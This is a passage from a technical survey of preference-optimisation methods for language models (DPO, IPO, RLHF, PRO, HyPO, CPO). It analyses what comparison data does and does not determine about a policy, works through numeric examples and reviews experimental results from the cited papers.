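$$(0.4m,\; 0.6m,\; 0.6(1-m),\; 0.4(1-m)), \qquad 0 < m < 1,$$

and the target is the one with $m = 0.5$. The exact probability that C ranks above B would settle the value of $m$, because it connects the two pairs.

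The general rule follows from the graph of comparisons between trajectories, or comparison graph. A ranking of several trajectories links all of them at once, which is why Fang and colleagues represent ranking data as a hypergraph, a graph whose links can join more than two points. If the graph falls into connected parts $G_1, \dots, G_K$, exact ranking probabilities fix the ratios inside each part. The policies that fit are therefore

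$$\pi(\tau) = m_k\, \frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\pi^*(G_k)} \quad \text{for } \tau \text{ in } G_k, \qquad m_1 + \dots + m_K = 1.$$

Each part has one free constant, its total probability $m_k$, and the only restriction is that these constants add up to one. An unseen trajectory is a part by itself, so the probability left over for unseen trajectories can be split among them in any proportion.

Connecting 100 trajectories through comparisons takes at least 99 pairs, or roughly 250 if the pairs are random. A typical preference data set has one pair per prompt, which links two outputs and leaves every other possible output isolated.

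Even a connected graph can leave the policy poorly determined in practice. Suppose only 100 comparisons of B with C connect the two pairs above. If the preference is near one half, its estimated log-odds have a standard error of about 0.2. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of that size changes the ratio between the two pairs' total probabilities by a factor of $e^2$, or about seven.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, prove the corresponding result for DPO. They assume that preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model and that both answers in a pair are sampled independently from one distribution $\mu$. The target then minimises the average DPO loss for any $\mu$, and it is the only minimiser if $\mu$ gives every answer a positive probability.

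If $\mu$ leaves out some answers, there are infinitely many minimisers. Given any solution, we can get another by multiplying the probabilities of all the sampled answers by a constant between 0 and 1 and spreading the remaining probability over the omitted answers in any way. The constant can be arbitrarily small, so a policy can fit the comparisons perfectly and almost never produce any of the answers in them. The uniqueness result requires independent sampling, which eventually pairs every sampled answer with every other and so connects the graph. The A–B and C–D data cover all four trajectories but don't connect the graph.

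### Coverage

These results concern perfect fits. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that a small error can be enough for DPO to put probability on unseen responses. In their counterexample there are three possible responses, and the reference policy produces only two of them. They assume that the reward implied by the trained policy has a small average squared error, $\varepsilon$, on the reference policy's samples, and that it even has the right additive constant, which comparisons cannot determine.

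Suppose the implied reward is too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ on both responses that the reference produces. This multiplies their probabilities by $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, and the remaining probability goes to the third response. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.01 gives the third response 9.5% of the probability, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%. Since the reference never produces this response, the KL penalty is infinite and $J$ is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss.

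They conclude that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that no policy gives any response more than some factor $C$ times its probability under the reference. Under this condition, DPO falls short of the best possible $J$ by at most order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

Online reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs a weaker condition than DPO. It first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then maximises $J$ with that reward, using samples from the policy in training. The KL penalty therefore applies to the policy's current responses, including those no rater has seen, whereas DPO enforces it only on responses in its data. Song and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$. The factor $C$ then needs to apply only to policies within that distance.

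The limit on the rewards is necessary, because a reward model that gave the third response an ever larger reward would reproduce the counterexample. Developers usually clip or normalise rewards, so the assumption is realistic. But the guarantee can be weak. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20, so a policy can still make some responses hundreds of millions of times more probable than the reference does.

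RLHF also does not recover the target from incomplete comparisons. It needs a reward for D, and rankings of A, B and C do not provide one. If the reward model gave D the same reward as A, RLHF would produce D 6% of the time instead of 20%. The final policy is unique once the reward model is fixed, but it depends on a reward for D that the rankings do not determine.

### Why preferred answers can become less likely

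During DPO training, the probability of the preferred answers often falls along with that of the rejected ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the loss also falls.

DPO allows this fall because halving the probabilities of both answers in a pair leaves the loss unchanged, provided that the lost probability goes to answers outside the data. But the loss has no gradient along a direction in which it doesn't change, so this invariance alone cannot explain why the fall is so common.

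Suppose each trajectory $\tau$ had its own parameter $\theta_\tau$ and a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_\tau}$. A gradient step on one pair would add some $\delta > 0$ to the winner's parameter, subtract $\delta$ from the loser's and leave the others unchanged. The winner's term would grow by a factor of $e^\delta$ and the sum of all the terms by a smaller factor, so the winner's probability would always rise. A step on a single pair can therefore lower the winner's probability only if trajectories share parameters.

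A toy model shows how shared parameters can raise the probability of an answer that was never compared. Suppose a language model must answer "Yes", "No" or "Never", and its internal state contains one number for agreement. The three answers have weights of 1, −1 and −2 on this number, and raising it by one multiplies each answer's probability by $e$ to the power of its weight, before normalisation. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises the agreement number, because a higher number lowers "Never" faster than "No", but it also raises "Yes". If the probabilities start at 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", raising the number by one reduces the loss and changes the probabilities to 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46.

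Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive the condition for such a fall. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities with respect to the network's parameters. After a small DPO step, the change in the winner's log-probability is a positive multiple of

$$\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l.$$

The winner becomes less likely when the two gradients point in similar directions and the loser's is longer. In the toy model the gradients are −0.15 for the winner, "No", and −1.15 for the loser, "Never", so the expression is $0.02 - 0.17$, which is negative. Jian and colleagues also state that the winner's probability can never fall by more than the loser's, which is true of log-probabilities but not of probabilities. In the toy model the probability of "No" falls by 32 percentage points and that of "Never" by only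 four.

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed, and the answer was a single token. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table gives averages over ten such runs.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Preferred token's probability: start | Lowest in training | Notable rising tokens with a different meaning |
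|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to variants of the preferred answer, such as lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, tokens with a different or opposite meaning gained probability. Earlier work had attributed the effect to conflicts between training examples, long answers or limited model capacity. But the effect appeared with a single prompt and one-token answers, so neither conflicts between examples nor long answers are necessary for it. It also appeared without the fine-tuning stage and with IPO in place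 of DPO.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the network's hidden embeddings, the vectors it computes before predicting each token. The score is the inner product of the preferred answer's summed embeddings and the rejected answer's, minus the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that embeddings are parameters that training can move independently, so they tested the score on real data. They split UltraFeedback into groups of 512 pairs by score and trained on each group separately. The higher the score, the more the preferred answers' log-probability fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the falls.

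The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models solely to refuse unsafe requests, which both models already did most of the time. They had each model write two answers to each unsafe prompt and labelled refusals as preferred. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on new prompts.

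The comparison graph helps explain this result. Comparing two refusals fixes the ratio of their probabilities but does not determine how often the model refuses, just as the A–B and C–D comparisons do not determine $m$. Shared parameters then moved the models toward refusing less often. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates instead. Pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer tend to score low, so this filter favours comparisons that link the two kinds of answer.

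Probability can also move to unlabelled answers while the preferred ones gain. Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a small Qwen model. They trained it to prefer five correct answers to five incorrect ones, leaving the model's most likely answer out of the data. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, but the omitted answer gained too. This was one prompt on one model, so it shows only that such a shift can happen.

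The probability of preferred answers should sometimes fall. In the four-trajectory example with $\beta = 0.1$, C beats both A and B, but its probability falls from 20% to 10% when the policy reaches the target, because D has the other 90%. If D is missing from the data, good generalisation would look exactly like likelihood displacement.

Song and colleagues deliberately produced this case, using 100 responses described by 16 shared features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. The best response was not among those 50. DPO and online reinforcement learning both lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best one. In another run, with 500 responses that shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, regardless of their rewards. Plain gradient descent with one $\theta_\tau$ per response and a uniform start would have lowered that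 average, because the changes to the seen parameters sum to zero and the sum of their exponentials can only grow. Some other choice in that set-up, such as the starting policy or the optimiser, must therefore have contributed.

### Remedies

A remedy can keep the preferred answers from becoming less likely, select one policy among those that fit the rankings, or add the missing comparisons. Recovering the target policy requires new comparisons or correct assumptions about the unseen trajectories.

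Jian and colleagues address the fall directly by adding a penalty whenever the loser's gradient is longer than the winner's. If the two gradients are equally long or the loser's is shorter, $g_w \cdot g_l$ cannot exceed $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$, so a small DPO step cannot lower the winner's probability. It is more common to add a supervised term that rewards higher probability on the preferred answers. In the safety experiment, this term also prevented the drop in refusals, but refusal rates rose less than with filtered data. When D is unseen, such a term pushes $c$ towards 1.25 and the probability of D towards zero, however good D is.

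Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, change the loss itself. They show that the average DPO loss has the same gradient as a sum of two terms:

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[s(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12 \,\big\|\, q_\theta(y,y')\big)\Big].$$

Here $s(y)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats another sampled answer, minus one half, and $q_\theta(y,y')$ is the preference probability implied by the policy. The KL divergence is between two coin flips with these probabilities. The first term contains all the preference labels. The second is a regulariser that pulls every preference towards a tie, and so the policy towards the reference. Standard DPO computes both terms on the labelled pairs alone, which again leaves the policy's probabilities for other answers undetermined.

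The regulariser needs no labels, so in principle it can cover every possible answer. Guo and colleagues prove that when it does, any minimiser of the loss gives all unseen answers the same ratio of policy to reference probability. Labelled answers get a higher ratio if their scores are positive and a lower one if their scores are negative.

Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so PRO groups all the unlabelled answers into one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled answers, which takes almost no compute to calculate. PRO's loss has a minimiser if the regulariser has enough weight. For pairwise data, one version of PRO is equivalent to DPO with artificial ties added, in which the hyper response wins half of its comparisons with each labelled answer.

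With long outputs, the hyper response does more to keep the labelled answers from losing probability than to control the rest. Two labelled answers might each have a probability below one in a billion, so the hyper response, which covers all unseen answers, holds nearly all the probability before and after training, and its score stays close to zero. Because that score barely moves, the loss rises if the winner and loser both become less likely. But keeping the total probability of unseen answers near one hardly restricts which of them the model produces. Guo and colleagues accept that PRO cannot distinguish between these answers, and argue that most of them start with such low probabilities that moderate increases do little harm.

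In their experiments, PRO raised the probability of preferred answers. When they trained Pythia-6.9B on a set of human preferences with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's answers grew much longer and its win rate fell, while PRO's length and win rate stayed steady. They also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and selected the best $\beta$ for each method. The pairwise version of PRO scored 20.2% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, against 18.4% for DPO. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it scored 29.0% against DPO's 19.2%. DPO was slightly ahead on ARC's science questions, at 61.8% against 61.3%. After they discarded 99% of the approved answers from a data set with approve-or-reject labels, a first run won only 5.6% of its comparisons, and increasing the regulariser's weight raised this to 57.2%.

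HyPO, Song and colleagues' method, adds to DPO an explicit penalty on the policy's KL divergence from the reference, estimated from unlabelled samples of the current policy. The objective therefore penalises moving probability to unseen answers. On summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence fell from 69 with DPO to 49 with HyPO, and the win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 45 to 27 and the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. Sampling made training slower, at four to five hours instead of one to two, and HyPO still won less often than PPO had in earlier work.

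The next table shows the results of these methods on the four-trajectory example when raters compare A, B and C but never D, with $\beta = 1$ and exact preference probabilities.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| DPO with a very small KL term | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| PRO with equal weight on every pair | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| RLHF, if the reward model gives D the same reward as A | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

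Each method gives a single answer, and all of them put less than 92% on D because the data contain no evidence that D is good. PRO also changes ratios that the data determine. C is 1.5 times as probable as A under the target but only 1.1 times as probable under PRO, because the invented ties pull every score towards zero. A larger KL term would have a similar effect on DPO.

Labelled samples from the current policy add information. If the policy has $c = 0.1$ and raters compare two independent samples from it, about 15% of the pairs contain D and another trajectory. The policy's scores imply that D beats C 98% of the time, but raters prefer D only 57% of the time, so training lowers D's probability. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the target is a stationary point of DPO with such online samples, meaning the average gradient there is zero.

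Training on fresh samples from the policy corrects the probability of trajectories it produces too often, but those samples may never include a good trajectory that it rarely or never produces. The policy with $c = 1.25$ never samples D, so its training data never shows that raters would prefer D. Mixing in samples from the reference policy would help, since the reference produces D 10% of the time.

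### Why softmax policies do not escape

A language model's softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every possible output has a positive probability under both the reference and the trained policy, as long as the sampling method doesn't cut off unlikely tokens. This removes the infinite KL penalty in Song and colleagues' counterexample. It also meets the condition of Calandriello and colleagues' uniqueness result, so the target would be the only minimiser with unlimited samples from the reference.

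A finite data set still omits almost every trajectory. The training loss depends on the trajectories in the data, and D can be absent from the data even if the policy samples it with positive probability. In the family of policies that fit when D is unseen, the softmax rules out only the end point $c = 1.25$, where D has probability zero, so the policy with $c = 0.1$ remains.

Song and colleagues give a second construction for this case, in which one response has a tiny but positive probability under the reference. Suppose that probability is one in 10,000, all true rewards are equal, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the trained policy's implied reward is 1 too high on this response and correct everywhere else, the average squared error under the reference is 0.0001. But the policy produces this response 69% of the time, because the error multiplies the response's odds by $e^{1/\beta} = e^{10}$, or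 about 22,000.

If the response really is better by 1, the same arithmetic gives it 69% under the target, but eight samples from the reference would include it for only about one prompt in 1,250. Finite data from the reference therefore cannot reliably distinguish a policy that has found an excellent rare response from one that has overestimated a mediocre response.

Drawing more sets of samples doesn't by itself connect the comparison graph. Even if each of Zou and colleagues' three epochs used eight new trajectories per question, the three sets would usually share no trajectories, because complete outputs of hundreds of tokens rarely repeat. Equation 8 would then determine the ratios within each set, but not the ratios between sets or the probabilities of trajectories outside them. Any link between the sets would come from the network's shared parameters.

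Developers can measure where training has moved probability by sampling the trained policy and sorting its outputs into kinds, such as refusals and compliant answers. If none of 100 independent outputs for a prompt is of a given kind, the policy produces that kind for that prompt at most about 3% of the time, with 95% confidence. This check would have shown the drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, a drop that was not visible in the DPO loss.

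## Orders without probabilities

Even when raters compare every trajectory with every other, the data may not contain ranking probabilities. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) noted in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of preference data sets at the time used a single rater or published only the majority's choice. Such data record which answer won but not how often it would win, so they give a single order, called a hard ordering, rather than the probability of each possible order.

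A hard ordering rules out very little. In the four-trajectory example, the target's log-ratio scores have the order D, C, B, A. Any policy with this order must give D more than its reference probability of 0.1 and A less than its reference probability of 0.4, because the ratios of policy to reference average 1 under the reference. But D's probability can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 1. The targets for $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ both have this order, but the first gives D a probability of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.9.

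### Why score gaps grow without limit

Suppose two trajectories are equally probable under the reference, and 80% of raters prefer the first. If $g$ is the first trajectory's score minus the second's, the average DPO loss is

$$0.8 \log(1 + e^{-g}) + 0.2 \log(1 + e^{g}).$$

Its minimum is at $g = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, where the Bradley-Terry probability is 80%. Since $g$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the policy's odds, these odds are $4^{1/\beta}$. The first trajectory therefore has a probability of 80% for $\beta = 1$ and 53% for $\beta = 10$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference, as intended.

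If all raters prefer the first trajectory, the loss reduces to $\log(1 + e^{-g})$. Its slope, $-1/(1 + e^{g})$, is negative for every $g$, so the loss has no minimum.

| Score gap | Loss | Second trajectory's probability, $\beta = 1$ | Second trajectory's probability, $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 27% | 48% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.005% | 27% |
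| 50 | $2 \times 10^{-22}$ | $2 \times 10^{-20}$% | 0.7% |

The second trajectory's probability approaches zero for any $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ only means that the score gap must grow further first.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same thing happens when the true preference is 80% but the data contain only a few labels. Three raters would all agree 52% of the time, and with only one rater the data are always unanimous. One time in five, that single label favours the worse trajectory, and the gap grows without limit in the wrong direction.

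Full rankings do not help if each set of trajectories has only one ranking. Under the target's scores, the order D, C, B, A has probability 0.13. Doubling all the scores raises it to 0.27, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.93. The Plackett-Luce loss for this order therefore keeps falling as the scores spread apart, and the policy ends up with all its probability on D.

Finite best-fitting scores exist only if, for every division of the trajectories into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, meets this condition and gives all three the same score. The condition fails if any trajectory has only lost. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect many such trajectories in real data, where most answers appear once or twice.

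In practice, training stops long before the scores become infinite, and a network with shared weights can't fit every label separately. The size of the gaps then depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs and the architecture as well as $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. AutoTool's cross-entropy and GVPO avoid the problem because their numerical rewards set finite targets.

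### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues respond with identity preference optimisation (IPO). Their general objective maximises the average of an increasing function $\Psi$ of the preference probability, minus the usual KL penalty. If $\Psi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, the best policy is the target $\pi^*$. But this $\Psi$ is infinite at $p = 1$, so no finite penalty can offset it. IPO instead uses $\Psi(p) = p$, which never exceeds 1.

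The resulting loss for a labelled pair is, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big[s_\theta(\tau_w) - s_\theta(\tau_l) - \tfrac12\Big]^2.$$

The one half arises because each comparison enters the loss twice, once with the winner first, where the score gap $g$ is fitted to 1, and once with the loser first, where $-g$ is fitted to 0. The sum $(g-1)^2 + g^2$ is smallest at $g = 1/2$. Without the factor $\beta$, the target gap between log-ratios is $1/(2\beta)$.

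With two trajectories and unanimous raters, IPO therefore chooses the same policy as DPO would if 62% of raters preferred the winner. When the reference makes both trajectories equally probable, IPO's policy gives the winner a probability of 62% for $\beta = 1$, 99% for $\beta = 0.1$ and 51% for $\beta = 10$, so $\beta$ again controls the distance from the reference. If 80% of raters agree, the weighted average of IPO's targets $+1/2$ and $-1/2$ is 0.3, whereas DPO's target is 1.39.

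With more trajectories, the gaps of one half can conflict. Suppose the data contain three comparisons, in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. The gap between A and C must be the sum of the other two, so all three cannot be one half. The best compromise is a gap of 1/3 between A and B, 1/3 between B and C, and 2/3 between A and C. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained small policies on this data set. DPO moved all the probability to A for every value of $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when $\beta$ was large.

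When both trajectories in a pair are independent samples from a distribution $\mu$ that covers everything the reference can produce, IPO has a single minimiser:

$$\pi_{\text{IPO}}(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{p(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability that $\tau$ beats a random opponent from $\mu$. *Explicit Preference Optimization* describes this as the usual KL-penalised objective with the average win probability as the reward. In the four-trajectory example, with opponents drawn from the reference, the win probabilities are 37% for A, 53% for B, 62% for C and 68% for D.

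| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, $\beta = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| IPO, $\beta = 1$ | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Target, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| IPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

IPO thus has a unique minimiser, but it is not $\pi^*$. Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the IPO scores of any two trajectories differ by at most 1, however large the difference in their rewards. IPO's minimiser also depends on which opponents the data contain, whereas DPO's does not when preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO, like DPO, restricts only the ratios between answers' probabilities.

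Other losses also stop the gaps from diverging. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO, IPO and the earlier method SLiC as three standard ways to train a classifier. SLiC uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - g)$, which is zero once the winner leads by 1. With unanimous labels, every gap of 1 or more is a minimiser. With either 80% or 99% agreement, the minimum is at a gap of exactly 1, so the loss recovers which trajectory the raters prefer but not how strongly. When Tang and colleagues trained language models to summarise text, the losses performed similarly once each had a suitable $\beta$.

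In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to measure the strength of a preference directly, using response times, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. They rank each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and fit a Plackett-Luce model in which the items are comparisons and the scores are reward differences. On synthetic data, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match a Bradley-Terry model. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, such rankings determine the rewards up to a linear transformation. The transformation's unknown multiplier has the same effect as an unknown $\beta$, so a family of policies would still fit the rankings.

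### Learning a teacher's order

Recovering probabilities is not always the aim. Han, Wu and Huang (2026), in *Order-Only On-Policy Distillation*, train a small student model to learn only the order in which a larger teacher ranks the possible next tokens. The student writes an answer, and at each position the teacher lists its eight most probable next tokens in order. If $z_i$ is the student's logit (its score before the softmax) for the teacher's $i$-th choice, the loss at that position is

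$$\frac{1}{7} \sum_{i=1}^{7} \log\big(1 + e^{-(z_i - z_{i+1})}\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss for the seven adjacent pairs. If all seven are in the right order, so are all 28 pairs.

The method deliberately leaves the gaps between token probabilities undetermined. A teacher that gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% gives them 94% and 6% at half the temperature, and 67% and 33% at double the temperature. These three different policies produce the same training signal. The loss also does not set the total probability of tokens outside the top eight. Like the DPO loss with unanimous labels, it has no minimum, so the student's final probabilities depend on when training stops.

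Han and colleagues compared this with ordinary on-policy distillation, which matches the teacher's probabilities for the same eight tokens. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the HMMT25, AIME24 and AIME25 mathematics competitions. All the models are from the Qwen3 family.

| Student | Teacher | Untrained student | Probability matching | Order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14B | 62.2 | 64.0 | 64.6 |
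| 4B | 14B | 61.5 | 60.9 | 63.2 |
| 4B | 8B | 61.5 | 61.3 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B | 14B | 37.7 | 39.1 | 39.4 |
| 1.7B | 8B | 37.7 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 37.7 | 38.0 | 40.9 |

The order-only student had the higher average for all six pairs and won 14 of the 18 individual comparisons. With the 1.7B student and 8B teacher, probability matching peaked after 20 steps and then fell below the untrained student, while the order-only student kept improving. A Plackett-Luce loss on the whole list scored 40.6%, against 40.7% for the adjacent pairs.

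Part of the advantage may come from an untuned baseline. In the main comparison, probability matching used a fixed teacher temperature of 1, but in a separate test the best temperature varied between pairs, from 0.25 to 2. Avoiding this tuning is still a practical benefit.

Han and colleagues also measured how closely the 1.7B student resembled its 8B teacher. The order-only student's probabilities were further from the teacher's throughout training, and the distance grew. But by the end its order agreed better with the teacher's on Kendall's τ, a measure based on the number of pairs that two orders rank the same way. The method therefore produced a student that was better at mathematics but did not recover the teacher's policy. They conclude that the order is sufficient for distillation, which is plausible for accuracy in mathematics but would not hold for a use that needs the teacher's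 probabilities.

### Two orders that can disagree

Han and colleagues' loss orders trajectories by the student's own probabilities, but DPO and the theorem of Zou and colleagues order them by log-ratio score. The two orders can differ, as they did for B and D in the four-trajectory example. The difference can be extreme if the reference strongly favours the worse trajectory.

For example, suppose the reference gives the preferred trajectory a probability of 0.01 and the dispreferred one 0.99, with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 1$. Multiplying 0.01 by $e$ and renormalising gives target probabilities of about 0.027 and 0.973. The target still produces the dispreferred trajectory about 36 times as often as the preferred one, because the reward gap is too small to move the target further from the reference.

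Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO fails in such cases. Their main theorem is that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the target policy gives every preferred answer a higher probability than the dispreferred one.

The example is a counterexample because the target violates Yang and colleagues' condition but is still the only minimiser of the average DPO loss. The target's log-ratio scores are $\log(0.0267/0.01) \approx 0.98$ and $\log(0.973/0.99) \approx -0.02$. They differ by exactly 1, the reward gap, so the identity behind DPO holds. With this gap, raters prefer the better trajectory 73% of the time and the worse one 27%. Averaged over both kinds of label, the loss is 0.58 at the target and 0.69 at the reference. A policy that makes both trajectories equally probable has a loss of 1.25, because it implies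 that raters choose the better one 99% of the time.

The paper's appendix acknowledges that the identity holds whichever answer the target favours, but also states that the two objectives are equivalent only if the condition holds. The two halves of the proof assume different data. The "if" half uses Bradley-Terry preference probabilities, under which either answer can be labelled as preferred. The "only if" half takes a pair that violates the condition and argues that raising the preferred answer's probability further would lower the loss, which is true only if that answer wins every time. This step doesn't use the violation, so it would apply equally to pairs that meet the condition. Whether or not the condition holds, DPO and RLHF therefore have the same optimum when each answer is sometimes preferred, and different optima when the same answer always wins and rewards are finite.

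The argument does show that a falling DPO loss does not guarantee that a policy will produce the preferred answer more often. Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for the policies that improve on the reference but still favour the dispreferred answer. In the example, the target itself lies in this space, so an objection to the space is an objection to the KL-penalised goal, which RLHF shares.

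Yang and colleagues also argue that gradient descent can become trapped there. With one-sided labels, DPO's push on a pair starts at $\beta/2$ for any reference and weakens as the winner's score rises above the loser's. In the example, it falls to $0.01\beta$ by the time both trajectories are equally probable. The push never reaches zero or changes direction, so the policy would eventually make the winner more probable, but a training run of ordinary length may end first.

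Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), requires the winner's score to lead by an extra margin,

$$\gamma \left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau_w)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau_l)}\right).$$

In the example, any $\gamma$ above 0.036 makes the optimal policy favour the preferred trajectory. At $\gamma = 0.25$, the value used in the main experiments, the dispreferred trajectory's probability would drop from 97% to less than one in a billion, even though the reward gap is only 1. CPO's optimum therefore differs from $\pi^*$ by design. The formula can't apply literally to long answers, because their tiny probabilities would make the margin enormous, so the experiments presumably used a rescaled version.

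In those experiments, CPO beat both DPO and IPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It won 26.6% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.1% for DPO and 20.4% for IPO, and 32.6% on Arena-Hard, against 28.9% for DPO and 26.9% for IPO. Yang and colleagues then made the reference worse by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. From these references, DPO won 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% on AlpacaEval 2, and CPO won 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. DPO also left more pairs in the "undesirable" region than CPO did. These results are good evidence that a margin helps when the reference is poor and labels are one-sided. They do not support the theorem, because DPO with one-sided labels would miss the target even with a good reference.

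### How often models rank answers correctly

Chen and colleagues measured how often a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, which they call ranking accuracy. Reward accuracy, the more common measure for DPO, compares log-ratio scores instead. In the example with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, the target has perfect reward accuracy and zero ranking accuracy.

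Chen and colleagues tested preference-tuned models in 2024, and most of them, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, had ranking accuracies below 60% on common data sets. Training can succeed and still produce low accuracy, because the target itself may rank some pairs wrongly. They therefore also estimated the target's accuracy by applying the recovery formula to each pair, with the odds taken from the raters' votes.

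On AlpacaFarm, a data set that records how the raters split, four models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly. The target would have ranked 93% to 99% correctly, depending on the model, at the median of the $\beta$ values tested. Part of the low accuracy is explained by length, since longer answers have lower probabilities and preferred answers tend to be longer. Adjusting for length raised the models' accuracy only to 53% or 54%.

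Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO on human preference data. In the run they describe in detail, which used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs when the validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mostly because the gap widened on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. They prove that a pair's order becomes correct only when its loss falls to $\log(1 + e^{-\beta c})$, where $c$ is the log of the reference model's odds in favour of the rejected answer. If those odds are 99 to 1 and $\beta = 1$, the pair's loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.01.

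Higher ranking accuracy did not always mean better answers. Early in training, it rose along with the win rate, which is how often an automatic judge preferred the model's answers. Once the model had moved far from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

Yang and colleagues' 2026 experiments give a much lower estimate of the target's ranking accuracy, about 54% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta = 0.1$, because the target would favour the rejected answer in 45.5% of pairs. The two papers used different models and data, but they also measured the strength of preferences differently. Chen and colleagues treated unanimous raters as almost certain, which makes the odds enormous once they are raised to the power $1/\beta$. Yang and colleagues used reward differences that averaged only 0.02, equivalent to a 50.5% preference under the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and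 colleagues' method probably overstates how strong the preferences are, while Yang and colleagues' probably understates it. We cannot tell from the order of the answers alone which method is more accurate, so even the accuracy that a perfectly trained model should reach remains uncertain.

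## Scores that are not the log-ratio of a whole trajectory

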